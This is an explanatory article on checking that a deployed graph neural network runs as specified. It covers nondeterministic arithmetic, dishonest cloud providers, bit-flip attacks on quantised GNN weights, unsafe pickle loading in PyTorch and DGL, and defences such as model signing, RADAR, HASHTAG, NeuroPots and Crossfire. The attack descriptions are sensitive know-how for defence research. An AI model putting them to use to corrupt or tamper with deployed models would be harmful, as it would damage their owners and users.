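# Verifying that a deployed graph neural network runs as specified

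## What has to be checked when a graph neural network is deployed

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes on a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. The nodes may be people joined by friendships, or scientific papers joined by citations. The network updates its description of each node from the descriptions of that node's neighbours, and uses the result to classify nodes or predict new edges. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on running GNNs over very large graphs, lists uses including content recommendation at Pinterest, product recommendation at Alibaba and travel times in Google Maps.

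People who rely on a GNN often do not control the machine it runs on. For instance, a model's owner may upload it to a cloud service whose customers see only the model's answers. Program integrity means that the specified code, weights and procedure, and no others, produced those answers. The verifier is the party that wants evidence of this, such as the model's owner, a customer or an auditor. The prover, usually a server that the verifier does not trust, runs the computation and supplies the evidence.

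### A graph layer worked by hand

Each node starts with a list of numbers, called features, that describes it. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, tested their network on several graphs, including Cora, now a standard benchmark. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 features that record the words in each paper, and seven subject classes. Their graph convolution layer computes the matrix product S H W and then applies a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, to every entry. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

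H has one row of features per node. S is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and 1s along the diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour (a self-loop). Multiplying by S adds up the features in each neighbourhood. Multiplying by W, the weights adjusted in training, turns these sums into new features. A second layer takes the first layer's output as its H, so information travels up to two edges. Kipf and Welling also scale each entry of S by the degrees of its two nodes, which keeps repeated layers numerically stable. The example leaves out this scaling.

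Take three nodes in a row, with an edge between nodes 1 and 2 and another between nodes 2 and 3. Each inner bracket is one row of a matrix:

```
S     = [[1,1,0], [1,1,1], [0,1,1]]
H     = [[1,0], [0,1], [2,1]]
W     = [[1,2], [3,1]]

S H   = [[1,1], [3,2], [2,2]]
S H W = [[4,3], [9,8], [8,6]]
```

Node 2 is connected to both other nodes, so its row of S H is the sum of all three feature rows, [3,2]. Multiplying by W gives scores of 3·1 + 2·3 = 9 and 3·2 + 2·1 = 8. ReLU changes nothing, because every entry is positive. If the two columns are the scores for class 1 and class 2, every node is assigned to class 1. Computing H W first and then multiplying by S gives the same output. Peltekis and Dimitrakopoulos (2024) report in *GCN-ABFT* that recent GNN chips tend to use this order because it often needs fewer operations.

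Kipf and Welling worked in the transductive setting, where users query the same graph the model was trained on. They gave the network 20 labelled nodes per class and had it label others in that graph. A query in this setting is only a node's identifier, so a verifier can only pick among existing nodes, and the answer depends on a stored graph that the verifier may never have seen. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, introduced GraphSAGE, which learns a general rule for combining a neighbourhood's features and can apply it to graphs that were absent from training. In this inductive setting, a query includes a graph, so a verifier can design a test input from scratch.

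### What can depart from the specification

A production system has many more parts than S, H and W. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes a GNN used to rank friend suggestions on a social network with 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. Its code includes a sampler in Java and C++, a trainer in Python, and two outside libraries, PyTorch and DGL. The GNN writes an embedding for each user (the vector of numbers it computes for that node) to a store, and a separate ranking program reads the embeddings from there.

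Any of this software can differ from what the specification names, and even a difference that looks harmless can matter. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites measurements by Pham and colleagues in which changing the version of NVIDIA's libraries on identical hardware shifted a network's accuracy.

The weights and the stored graph are both data, but errors in them spread differently. All nodes share W, so one wrong weight affects every node. If the lower-right entry of W in the toy layer is 3 instead of 1, the output becomes [[4,5],[9,12],[8,10]] and all three nodes move to class 2. A missing edge has a local effect. Without the edge between nodes 2 and 3, the output is [[4,3],[4,3],[5,5]]. Node 1 keeps its scores, node 2 keeps its class with different scores, and node 3 ends in a tie, so checking only the classes of nodes 1 and 2 would not reveal the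 error.

The graph also changes over time. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (2025) describes a pipeline that rebuilds its graph every day. According to *RankGraph-2* (2026), Meta's full graph of who engaged with what is too large to build, so engineers have to design the construction step along with training and serving. Because a program produces the graph in such systems, a specification has to fix the construction rule and date as well as the graph file.

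Neighbour sampling makes the network's output partly random. In the friendship graph that Utushkin and colleagues describe, tens of millions of people can be within two steps of a single user, so their system draws a limited number of neighbours at each step. During training it draws only from friendships older than a cutoff date. Hamilton and colleagues likewise draw neighbours uniformly at random, with a new draw at every layer. Suppose node 2 of the toy layer may use itself and only one of its two neighbours. Its result is [4,3] if the draw picks node 1 and [8,6] if it picks node 3, and an honest run can produce either. Unless the specification fixes the random seed, a verifier cannot tell an unusual draw from a tampered one, and a prover who chooses the draws has some choice over the result.

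Arithmetic is a less obvious source of difference. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. GNNs do many additions, and by default the common library PyTorch Geometric lets a graphics processor (GPU) add neighbours' values in whatever order its threads finish. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) trained the same two-layer GraphSAGE network on Cora 1,000 times with identical inputs. They got 1,000 different sets of weights, though all the models reached a similar loss (the error that training minimises). When they made only training repeatable, about 12 percent of the output values still varied between inference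 runs, by a few parts in a million. Fixing the order of additions in both training and inference removed the differences but raised the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

Such small differences can change a node's predicted class, but they rarely do, and only nodes very close to the border between two classes are at risk. In a follow-up, *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) tested 100 ten-layer GraphSAGE models on 500 Cora nodes each. The models classified 405 nodes correctly on average. The researchers then ran a matrix multiplication of a carefully chosen size on the same GPU, which disturbed the order of the additions. The average fell to 403, although the inputs and weights had not changed.

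A fixed order of arithmetic on one machine also may not carry over to another. NVIDIA's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines, does not guarantee bit-identical results across chip architectures for any of them. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that re-implements the common operations so that the order stays the same on different hardware. Without something like this, a verifier can demand an exact match for stored files but has to allow a tolerance for computed results. A dishonest prover can then try to depart from the specification in ways that keep the results within that tolerance.

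The last part to check is the training procedure. A specification may include the data, settings and starting weights used to produce the model, but the verifier cannot tell from the finished weights whether the prover followed it. Models are also retrained. *ATLAS* describes daily or weekly retraining as typical, and Utushkin and colleagues periodically retrain their model from scratch. Each retraining makes the verifier's old reference values useless. Between refreshes, the ranking program uses embeddings computed from an older graph, so a verifier who recomputed an embedding from the current graph could find a mismatch even if the prover is honest.

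A GNN can pass all these checks and still give a bad answer. Related fields address this and other problems. Robustness research deals with altered inputs. *Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a credit-rating GNN facing forged links to users with high scores. Formal verification proves properties of the model itself, such as that a GNN flags every account sending 100 or more messages a minute as a bot. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) uses this example and shows that deciding whether such properties hold is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Ownership tests check whether a model was copied. *GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024) presents GrOVe, which compares embeddings to decide whether a suspect model derives from the owner's.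 In the tests of *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), it caught 74 percent of copies with a false positive rate of 0.4 percent. Unlike an integrity test, which should fail after any modification, an ownership test should still recognise a modified copy. *One for All and All for One* (Chilese, Mitev and colleagues, 2024) presents RAGE, which uses a GNN as the checking tool, detecting hijacked programs on embedded devices from traces of their execution.

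### Three causes, and what the verifier can see

Random hardware faults are the mildest case, because nobody is trying to deceive anyone. The machine's operator is normally the verifier and can read everything, including the weights, the graph and all intermediate results. The faults can still change the output. Peltekis and Dimitrakopoulos flipped single random bits in the arithmetic of GNNs on four benchmark graphs, and between 92.6 and 96.9 percent of the flips, depending on the graph, changed the class assigned to at least one node. They assumed that error detection protects the memory, so their experiment covers faults in the calculation but not corrupted weights or edges.

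An outside attacker can change the model without the operator's consent. *Securing Graph Neural Networks in MLaaS* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studies GNNs on rented cloud platforms, where the model is kept in a storage service until a server loads it. If the storage folder is misconfigured, a stranger may be able to replace the model with a poisoned one. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker flips a few chosen bits of the model's weights. Kazemi Abharian (2025) carried out this attack on GNNs in *Bit-Flip Fault Attack*.

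The verifier often knows a lot about the model before deployment but very little afterwards. Wu and colleagues distinguish a verifier with full knowledge, such as the owner, who has the weights and gradients, from one with limited knowledge, such as a hired auditor, who gets only embeddings and class probabilities. The verifier gets a small part of the real graph in the transductive setting, and collects a substitute graph suited to the same task in the inductive setting. After deployment, every verifier can use only the public query interface, which accepts a node identifier or, in the inductive setting, a node identifier and a graph. Wu and colleagues do not let the cloud server check itself, because they count malicious insiders among the attackers.

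The third cause is a dishonest provider. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), a paper on verifiable inference for neural networks in general, assumes that the prover may deviate in any way, including by computing incorrectly, forging outputs or using the wrong model. A provider has a commercial motive to do so, since a smaller model or an out-of-date graph costs less to run. The verifier in this case is typically a customer. In the workflow described in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the customer holds the input, the answer and a proof from the provider, but never learns the weights. With a transductive GNN, the input is only a node's identifier and the graph stays with the provider, so even a customer who had the weights could not recompute the answer.

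Evidence that is enough to rule out one cause of error can be useless against another. An operator who compares two sums inside the machine will catch a faulty multiplier, but a dishonest provider can report that the sums agreed when they didn't.

### Data integrity, procedure integrity and a disputed claim

A 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* divides integrity verification into data integrity, which covers the graphs and models a GNN system stores, and procedure integrity, which covers the steps of building the system, especially training. For data integrity, the survey cites a method by Javaheripi and colleagues that takes a hash signature from the clean model before deployment and checks it at run time. It also cites a method by He and colleagues that looks for inputs whose outputs shift when the model changes even slightly. For procedure integrity, it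 gives the example of Jia and colleagues, who verify training from the initial, intermediate and final models (a proof of training).

Researchers developed all of these techniques for other kinds of neural network. The survey says they can be "directly applied or easily adapted" to GNNs, because GNNs are built and run in similar ways. It also says that existing techniques focus on the training process or the trained model, and that the integrity of the graph data and of the inference process still needs work. Existing techniques therefore leave out the stored graph, the neighbour sampling and the arithmetic, which are the parts described above where GNNs differ most from other networks.

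Wu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, although three of them (Bang Wu, Xingliang Yuan and Shirui Pan) also co-wrote the survey. They write that studies of other neural networks may not apply to GNNs, for two reasons. GNNs usually have few layers, often just two, which changes how a test query exercises the weights. And a prediction depends on a node's neighbours as well as its own features, so a good test query has to take the surrounding graph into account.

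The survey's claim probably holds for hashing a weights file, since a hash function processes bytes whatever the kind of network. It is much less clearly true for test queries, given the objections of Wu and colleagues, or for re-running recorded training, where random sampling of neighbours and the order of additions can make two honestly performed runs give different results.

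## What attack experiments show about altered weights

Researchers first developed bit-flip attacks against image networks, where flipping a few bits can reduce a trained model to guessing. The standard attack worked very well on some GNNs and hardly at all on others.

### Why a single bit can matter

Engineers often quantise a network before deploying it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. In the common INT8 format, a weight is an 8-bit integer that the program multiplies by a fixed scale. The highest bit counts for −128, the next for 64, and so on down to 1.

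Take the toy layer from the previous section, with a scale of 0.025. Its upper-left weight is 1, stored as the integer 40. Flipping the lowest bit barely changes the output, while flipping the highest one moves all three nodes from class 1 to class 2:

```
bits       integer   weight   output after ReLU
00101000      40      1       [[4,3], [9,8], [8,6]]
00101001      41      1.025   [[4.025,3], [9.075,8], [8.05,6]]
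10101000     -88     -2.2     [[0.8,3], [0,8], [1.6,6]]
```

Flipping one bit of an INT8 weight changes it by at most 128 quantization steps. The change can be far larger in a 32-bit floating-point weight, where flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Researchers therefore usually consider INT8 networks harder to attack.

### The progressive attack on GNNs

Rakin, He and Fan introduced the progressive bit-flip attack in 2019. It runs the network on a batch of labelled examples and uses gradients to estimate which bits would raise the error most. It then tries the best candidates from each layer, keeps the most damaging flip and repeats.

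Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, tried this attack on INT8 versions of three kinds of GNN: the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling; the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums over neighbours and is common in chemistry. The scores below are means over ten runs. For the citation graphs Cora and CiteSeer, they are accuracies, and guessing would give about 0.14 and 0.17. For the two molecule datasets, they are AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

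| Model and dataset | Before | After random flips | After progressive attack | Flips (random / progressive) | Bits in model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 63 / 9 | 1.6 million |
| GAT, CiteSeer | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 63 / 10 | 3.8 million |
| GIN, ogbg-molhiv (HIV inhibition) | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 953 / 953 | 15.1 million |
| GIN, ogbg-moltoxcast (toxicity) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 2,662 / 2,662 | 16.6 million |

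The standard attack did little better than random flips on the molecules, but nine or ten flips were enough for it to succeed on the citation graphs, so GNNs do not always resist it.

Kummer and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Papers in a citation graph mostly cite papers in the same field, whereas a molecule's properties depend on how its atoms are joined. Model size doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, since the GINs have at most about ten times as many bits but in some cases needed a hundred or more times as many flips. The table is weak evidence for the task explanation, though, because the architecture changes along with the task. The toxicity model also started at 0.58, so it had little room to fall.

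Image networks reuse the same filter weights across an image, and GNNs have no such filters. This difference has also been suggested as the reason image networks are fragile, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, because the networks in the first two rows have no image filters either.

### Injective aggregation and the Weisfeiler-Leman test

Butane and isobutane have the same atoms. If we leave out the hydrogen, each is a graph of four carbon nodes and three edges. In butane the carbons form a row, and in isobutane one central carbon is joined to the other three. A network that predicts chemical properties has to tell such graphs apart.

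The Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL) is a simple procedure for telling two graphs apart. Every node starts with the same colour, or with a colour for its type of atom. In each round, every node gets a new colour determined by its old colour and the colours of its neighbours, counting repeats. If the two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different.

One round is enough to distinguish butane from isobutane, because butane has two nodes with one neighbour and two nodes with two neighbours, while isobutane has three nodes with one neighbour and one node with three. However, the test cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours.

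A GIN layer closely resembles a round of the 1-WL test. Each node multiplies its own features by an adjustable weight, adds its neighbours' features, and passes the result through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small ordinary neural network. The aggregation is injective if different neighbourhoods always produce different results. Averaging is not injective, since one neighbour with value 1 and two neighbours with value 1 have the same average. Plain addition can also fail, since 1 + 3 = 2 + 2, but a suitable MLP in the previous layer can map features to values whose sums differ whenever the neighbourhoods do. Xu and colleagues proved in 2019 that a GIN with enough layers, injective at every layer and in the final step that combines the nodes, separates every pair of graphs that 1-WL separates. GNNs that only pass information between neighbours cannot separate any other pairs.

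A small example shows how a flip can destroy this ability. Every carbon starts with the value 1, and each node adds its neighbours' values to its own. Butane's nodes get 2, 3, 3, 2 and isobutane's get 4, 2, 2, 2. Both sets add up to 10, so a plain total cannot distinguish the molecules. If the MLP is a single unit that computes ReLU(x − 3), the totals become 0 for butane and 1 for isobutane. If a flip then changes the sign of the weight on x, the unit computes ReLU(−x − 3), which is 0 for every node. Both totals are then 0, and any later layer that works from these values must give both molecules the same prediction.

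Real networks have many units, so if one loses a distinction, others may preserve it. Kummer and colleagues also show that a GIN can lose a distinction in one layer and recover it in a later one. The progressive attack typically flipped bits in only two of a GIN's five layers, which may be why the molecule models survived it.

### The Injectivity Bit Flip Attack

Kummer and colleagues designed the Injectivity Bit Flip Attack to make a GNN's outputs for different graphs alike. It starts from two batches of graphs for which the intact network gives very different outputs. It then uses the same step-by-step search as the progressive attack, but chooses flips that make the two sets of outputs more similar. Because it compares outputs with each other, it does not need correct labels. One version picks the batches only once. A second version picks them again after every step, which takes longer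 and worked better on only three of the eight datasets tested.

The researchers attacked five-layer INT8 GINs on eight datasets. Six contain molecules, and two come from social networks: COLLAB, for predicting a scientist's field from a collaboration network, and GITHUB_STARGAZERS, for predicting which kind of software project a group of users follows. The attack made the GINs' output random or nearly random with fewer than 33 bit flips on average. For the HIV model in the table, 33 flips would be about 0.0002 percent of the bits. The attack remained highly destructive when it selected graphs from only 1 percent of the training data.

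With the same number of search steps, the progressive attack barely affected the GINs on three molecule datasets and had no apparent effect on the GIN for the toxicity dataset from the table. On GITHUB_STARGAZERS the two attacks did equal damage, and on COLLAB one version of the new attack was slightly weaker than the progressive attack. These comparisons all use the same architecture, so they support the task explanation better than the table does.

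Whether the damage comes from lost injectivity is less certain. The new attack spread its flips over at least four layers, mostly in the MLPs that do the aggregation, which supports this explanation. However, it also matched or beat the progressive attack on GCNs, whose averaging is not injective to begin with. Some of the damage probably comes from forcing outputs together, which would ruin any classifier.

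### Which GNNs are more vulnerable

Kummer, Gansterer and Kriege (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Robustness and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks*, examined injectivity more directly. They randomly flipped bits of a chosen type in the 32-bit weights of untrained GINs, GCNs and a simpler summing network, then measured what share of the different graphs in a dataset each network could still distinguish. Over 101,250 runs on ten datasets, networks that lost more injectivity also tended to lose more of their ability to distinguish graphs (correlation of 0.52).

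Networks with ReLU were more vulnerable than networks with the smooth functions SiLU or sigmoid, and the paper's mathematics explains why. Suppose two nodes differ in at most d of the numbers entering a layer with m outputs and b-bit weights. An attacker can make the nodes indistinguishable by zeroing every weight that multiplies a differing number, which takes on the order of d·m·b bit flips. With ReLU, flipping only the sign bits can be enough, because ReLU turns negative results into zero, and the bound falls to d·m. For d = 4, m = 64 and b = 32, that reduces the bound from 8,192 flips to 256. These are worst-case bounds, and in special cases a single flip is enough.

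The experiments flipped between 1 and 95 percent of the chosen bits. In a network with 100,000 weights, even 1 percent of the sign bits is 1,000 flips, so the results do not show how much 30 well-chosen flips would harm a trained SiLU network. Networks were also slightly more vulnerable on graphs whose neighbouring nodes share labels, and slightly less vulnerable with more input features. Both correlations were about 0.1 in magnitude and appeared only for flips in the first layer.

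For trained networks with 32-bit weights, the main evidence comes from Kazemi Abharian, whose attack targets one layer at a time. A single bit flip in the second layer of a GraphSAGE model reduced its accuracy on Cora from 79.8 to 66 percent, and 22 flips reduced it to 13 percent. A GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 81 to 21 percent after 22 flips in its last layer, but only to 68 percent after 917 flips in its first layer. Kazemi Abharian ranks GIN and GraphSAGE as the most vulnerable architectures, but GIN's results don't fit this ranking well. Flipping 40 bits in a middle layer cut its accuracy on Cora from 64 to 33 percent, while 409 flips in the same layer lowered its accuracy on PubMed, a larger citation graph, by only about five points. At the lowest flip rates, the attack reduced accuracy by just one percentage point more than random flips did in five of six comparisons.

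The damage from altered weights can also depend on how the network combines nodes into a description of the whole graph. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025) ran the injectivity attack on GINs with floating-point weights. Its proposed method, RS-Pool, describes a graph by the dominant direction of its node embeddings, scaled to a fixed length, so corrupted values cannot inflate the result without limit. On a protein dataset, the paper reports post-attack accuracy of 69.6 percent with RS-Pool and 57.0 percent with ordinary summing. On ER_MD, a small-molecule dataset, the two methods performed about the same, at 55.5 and 55.2 percent.

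These results don't give a reliable ranking of architectures, because the task, the layer attacked, the activation function and the pooling step can each matter as much as the choice among GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and GIN.

### How realistic the attacks are

The GNN experiments altered weights in software and assumed that an attacker could make the same changes in a running machine. The injectivity attack assumes INT8 weights and an attacker who can flip exactly the chosen bits, knows the network's structure and has some training data. Its designers call this gray-box, but the attack ranks bits by gradient, which also requires knowing the weights. *Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending GNNs, describes much the same assumptions as white-box. It also notes that researchers consider more than 25 flips difficult and treat 50 as an upper limit. The injectivity attack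 averages under 33 flips, which is feasible by this standard, but not easy.

On a cloud service, the attacker's program has to share hardware with the GNN. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated such an attack between users of a shared NVIDIA A6000 GPU. One bit flip reduced an image model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. Error-correcting memory was the recommended protection, but Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that it can only slow newer Rowhammer attacks. In *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, Amir (2026) describes a further attack, GPUThor, that also casts doubt on this advice. Sims adds that nobody has reported these attacks outside research.

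Keeping a model's weights private and retraining it often may not protect it from bit-flip attacks. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that reduced ten quantised image, speech and language models to chance accuracy without knowing the weights or having to hit exact bits. Successful runs needed a median of at most 24 flips, and the attack remained effective while the victim kept training the model. The damage came from the small parts of a quantised model that engineers leave at higher precision. None of the ten models was a GNN, but a quantised GNN with such parts could plausibly have the same weakness. The attacker would still need to know the architecture and get onto the same machine. Someone with access to a cloud customer's model storage would find it easier to replace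 the whole model.

The assumptions fit an edge device better, such as a sensor or phone that runs the GNN locally. An attacker may have access to an identical device and can study the model there, according to the paper that introduced the injectivity attack. INT8 weights also suit small devices, and if the model rarely changes, the attacker has plenty of time to choose which bits to flip. In both settings, the flips can happen in working memory after the model has loaded. The stored file then remains correct, so a check only at load time would miss the attack.

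## Digests and signatures of code and weights

A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from a file of any length. The widely used SHA-256 always returns 32 bytes, and flipping a single bit of a weights file gives a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so a verifier who has recorded the digest of the correct file can detect any later change by hashing the file again. An operator can hash the file before a server loads the model and again while the model runs, although hashing speed limits how much the operator can check during a run.

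### Signing a model before it loads

An intruder who can replace both a model and the digest published next to it can make the two match. A digital signature makes the replacement detectable. The model's owner signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation released the format in June 2025. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model does not change. The verifying program in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) first checks the signature, then hashes the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. Because one signature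 covers the whole list, verification fails if an intruder combines this month's weights with last month's configuration file, even if both are genuine.

The verifier also has to specify whose signature to expect, since anyone can sign a model with their own key. Anyone who steals the owner's private key can sign anything in the owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by issuing a particular developer or automated job a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service also records every signature in a public log, where a company can spot a model that a rogue insider has signed in its name. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that since March 2025 NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

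The format accepts any files, including datasets. A GNN's owner can list the stored graph beside the weights, the model code, the sampling settings and a file that fixes the version and digest of every library. Two files that list the same edges in different orders describe the same graph but have different digests, so the program that writes the graph file has to sort the nodes and edges in a fixed order.

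A pipeline that rebuilds its graph every day also has to sign it every day. The signature shows that the graph came from the pipeline, but not that the pipeline followed the specified construction rule. CoSAI distinguishes integrity claims, which link a digest to a signer, from provenance claims, in which the signer also states the process and inputs that produced the file. A provenance claim could include the construction rule and date, but the verifier would still have to trust that the signer stated them correctly. Converting the weights to INT8 also changes their bytes, so the quantised model needs its own signature.

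### Signed files that are still unsafe

A signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. If someone poisoned the weights before the owner signed them, the signature is still valid. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid certificate. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with it between training and publication.

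Loading a PyTorch model file can itself do damage. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's format for storing almost any kind of object. Zero Day Initiative's *CVE-2025-23298* explains that pickle can run code while it rebuilds an object. PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting is meant to restrict a file to ordinary weights. In April 2025, the security researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run code even with this setting, which PyTorch's documentation had described as safe. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) rates the flaw as critical and lists version 2.6.0 as the fix.

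Another flaw that Zhou found in the same setting became public in January 2026. The loader did not properly check a file's instructions or declared sizes, so a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026). Version 2.10.0 fixed this flaw, but Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* records a different one in that version's loader for pt2 files.

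A verifier therefore has to check the signature before loading the file, because malicious code could interfere with any check that runs afterwards. Signatures let a server refuse files from strangers, but a trusted signer can unknowingly pass on an infected file. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* warns that running an untrusted model amounts to running untrusted code, and recommends distributing the weights separately from the Python code. CoSAI notes that an organisation can also ban pickle files. Safetensors, an alternative format, holds only arrays of numbers and their descriptions.

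File signatures do not address a related weakness in GNN software. DGL, one of the libraries in the friend-recommendation system described earlier, uses pickle to unpack messages that its distributed server receives over the network. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-3x5x-fw77-g54c* (2025) classes this as a remote code execution vulnerability. The attacker's data arrives in a message, so the files on disk can all still match their digests.

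### Checking weights in memory

CoSAI advises verifying a model just before loading it from disk, but this misses bits flipped later in memory. Hashing all the weights in memory before every answer would be thorough but slow, so researchers looked for faster checks, first for image networks.

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) relies on the fact that attackers mostly flip the top bit of an INT8 weight. It divides a layer's weights into groups, adds up each group, and keeps two bits from each sum M. These bits record whether M/128 and M/256, rounded down, are odd or even. Flipping one top bit changes M by 128, which always changes the bit for M/128. Two flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes the bit for M/256. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out and go undetected.

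RADAR makes such pairs hard to plan by adding or subtracting each weight according to a secret key and by forming groups from weights that are far apart in memory. Some pairs still cancel, but the attacker cannot tell which. When a group fails the check, RADAR sets all its weights to zero. On ResNet-18, an image network, ten flips reduced accuracy from 69.8 to 0.2 percent. RADAR detected about 9.6 of the ten flips on average, and with groups of 512 weights, zeroing the groups that failed raised accuracy to 60.7 percent. The check added less than 2 percent to the running time.

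*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) hashes only the layers that an attack is most likely to hit. For each weight in a layer, the program combines the weight with the current one-byte hash value, looks up the result in a shuffled table of the numbers 0 to 255, and uses the number it finds as the new value. No number appears twice in the table, so a change to a single weight always changes the final hash. If several weights in a layer change, the hash still matches with a probability of 1 in 256. On six image networks, hashing one to five layers was enough to detect all 50 attacks on each network. But an attacker who flipped bits only in the other layers would escape detection, and the attack that Kazemi Abharian ran on GNNs can target any chosen layer.

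In 2023, Liu and colleagues introduced NeuroPots, which plants decoy neurons in the network. As Kummer and colleagues explain in *Crossfire*, it multiplies a decoy's output by a factor and divides the weights that read this output by the same factor. For example, if a neuron outputs 2 and the next layer multiplies this by a weight of 0.5, the result is 1. With a factor of 2, the output becomes 4 and the weight 0.25, so the result is still 1. But a bit flip that adds 1 to the weight now changes the result by 4 instead of 2. Attacks that search for the most damaging bits will therefore tend to choose the decoys, whose weights the defender can restore from a clean copy. NeuroPots picks its decoys at random, so it may miss important neurons, and it does not detect flips in the remaining weights.

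### How Crossfire finds and repairs a changed weight

Kummer and colleagues designed Crossfire for GNNs, combining decoys with hashes. It first prunes a trained INT8 network by setting the smallest 75 percent of the weights in each layer to zero. Bit-flip attacks tend to target weights near zero, because flipping the top bit makes a small weight very large. Many flips will therefore hit a pruned weight, which the defender can restore exactly by setting it back to 0.

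To choose decoys, Crossfire runs ten unlabelled samples through the network, treats the predicted classes as correct and calculates how strongly the error depends on each weight. It totals these values for each neuron, and the neurons with the largest totals become decoys. In the experiments, decoys made up 1 to 10 percent of each layer. Crossfire gives each decoy its own scaling factor, which is larger for more sensitive neurons and deeper layers, and saves a clean copy of the decoy's weights.

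It then converts the network back to INT8 and computes reference hashes with Blake2b, a standard cryptographic hash function. Each layer gets a 4-byte digest of its whole weight matrix, and each row and column gets a 2-byte hash of the sum of its weights. Pruning and scaling have changed the model's bytes by this point, so an owner who also wants to sign the model has to sign this version.

While the network runs, Crossfire monitors the layer digests. If one of them no longer matches, it recomputes the row and column hashes for that layer and looks for places where a changed row crosses a changed column. In this small example, an attacker flips the top bit of the zero in row 2, column 3:

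```
               weights                                row sums        column sums
before   [[40,0,-12], [0,25,   0], [31,0,0]]        28,   25, 31     71, 25,  -12
after    [[40,0,-12], [0,25,-128], [31,0,0]]        28, -103, 31     71, 25, -140
```

Only row 2 and column 3 have new sums, so the changed weight is where they cross. If it belonged to a decoy, Crossfire would copy back the saved value. Otherwise, it compares the weight with the layer's original range, here −12 to 40. Because −128 is outside this range, Crossfire clears the highest bits one at a time until the value fits. Clearing one bit gives 0, which is correct. If neither method works, Crossfire sets the weight to zero. Finally, it recomputes the layer digest, and a match indicates that every weight in the layer has its original value.

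The repair becomes harder with more flips. Two flips in different rows and columns produce four crossings, two of which contain intact weights, and ten flips in one layer can produce 100. Setting an intact weight to zero does no harm if pruning had already set it to zero, but otherwise it adds a new error.

### Results on six molecular datasets

Kummer and colleagues tested Crossfire, NeuroPots and RADAR on five-layer GINs with INT8 weights, using the six molecular datasets from their earlier work on the injectivity attack. They ran 2,160 experiments with 5 to 55 bit flips, half with the injectivity attack and half with the progressive attack. All three defences detected nearly every attack. After 15 flips by the injectivity attack, Crossfire restored every weight in 41 percent of the networks and NeuroPots in 5 percent. RADAR never fully restored a network, because it can only set groups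 of weights to zero.

The next table shows the percentage of networks fully restored, averaged over all numbers of flips:

| Dataset | Injectivity attack: Crossfire | Injectivity attack: NeuroPots | Progressive attack: Crossfire | Progressive attack: NeuroPots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 48 | 10 | 30 | 35 |
| HIV (HIV inhibition) | 18 | 10 | 78 | 63 |
| MUV (virtual screening) | 20 | 3 | 28 | 12 |
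| PCBA (biological activity) | 38 | 3 | 95 | 17 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 38 | 17 | 43 | 52 |
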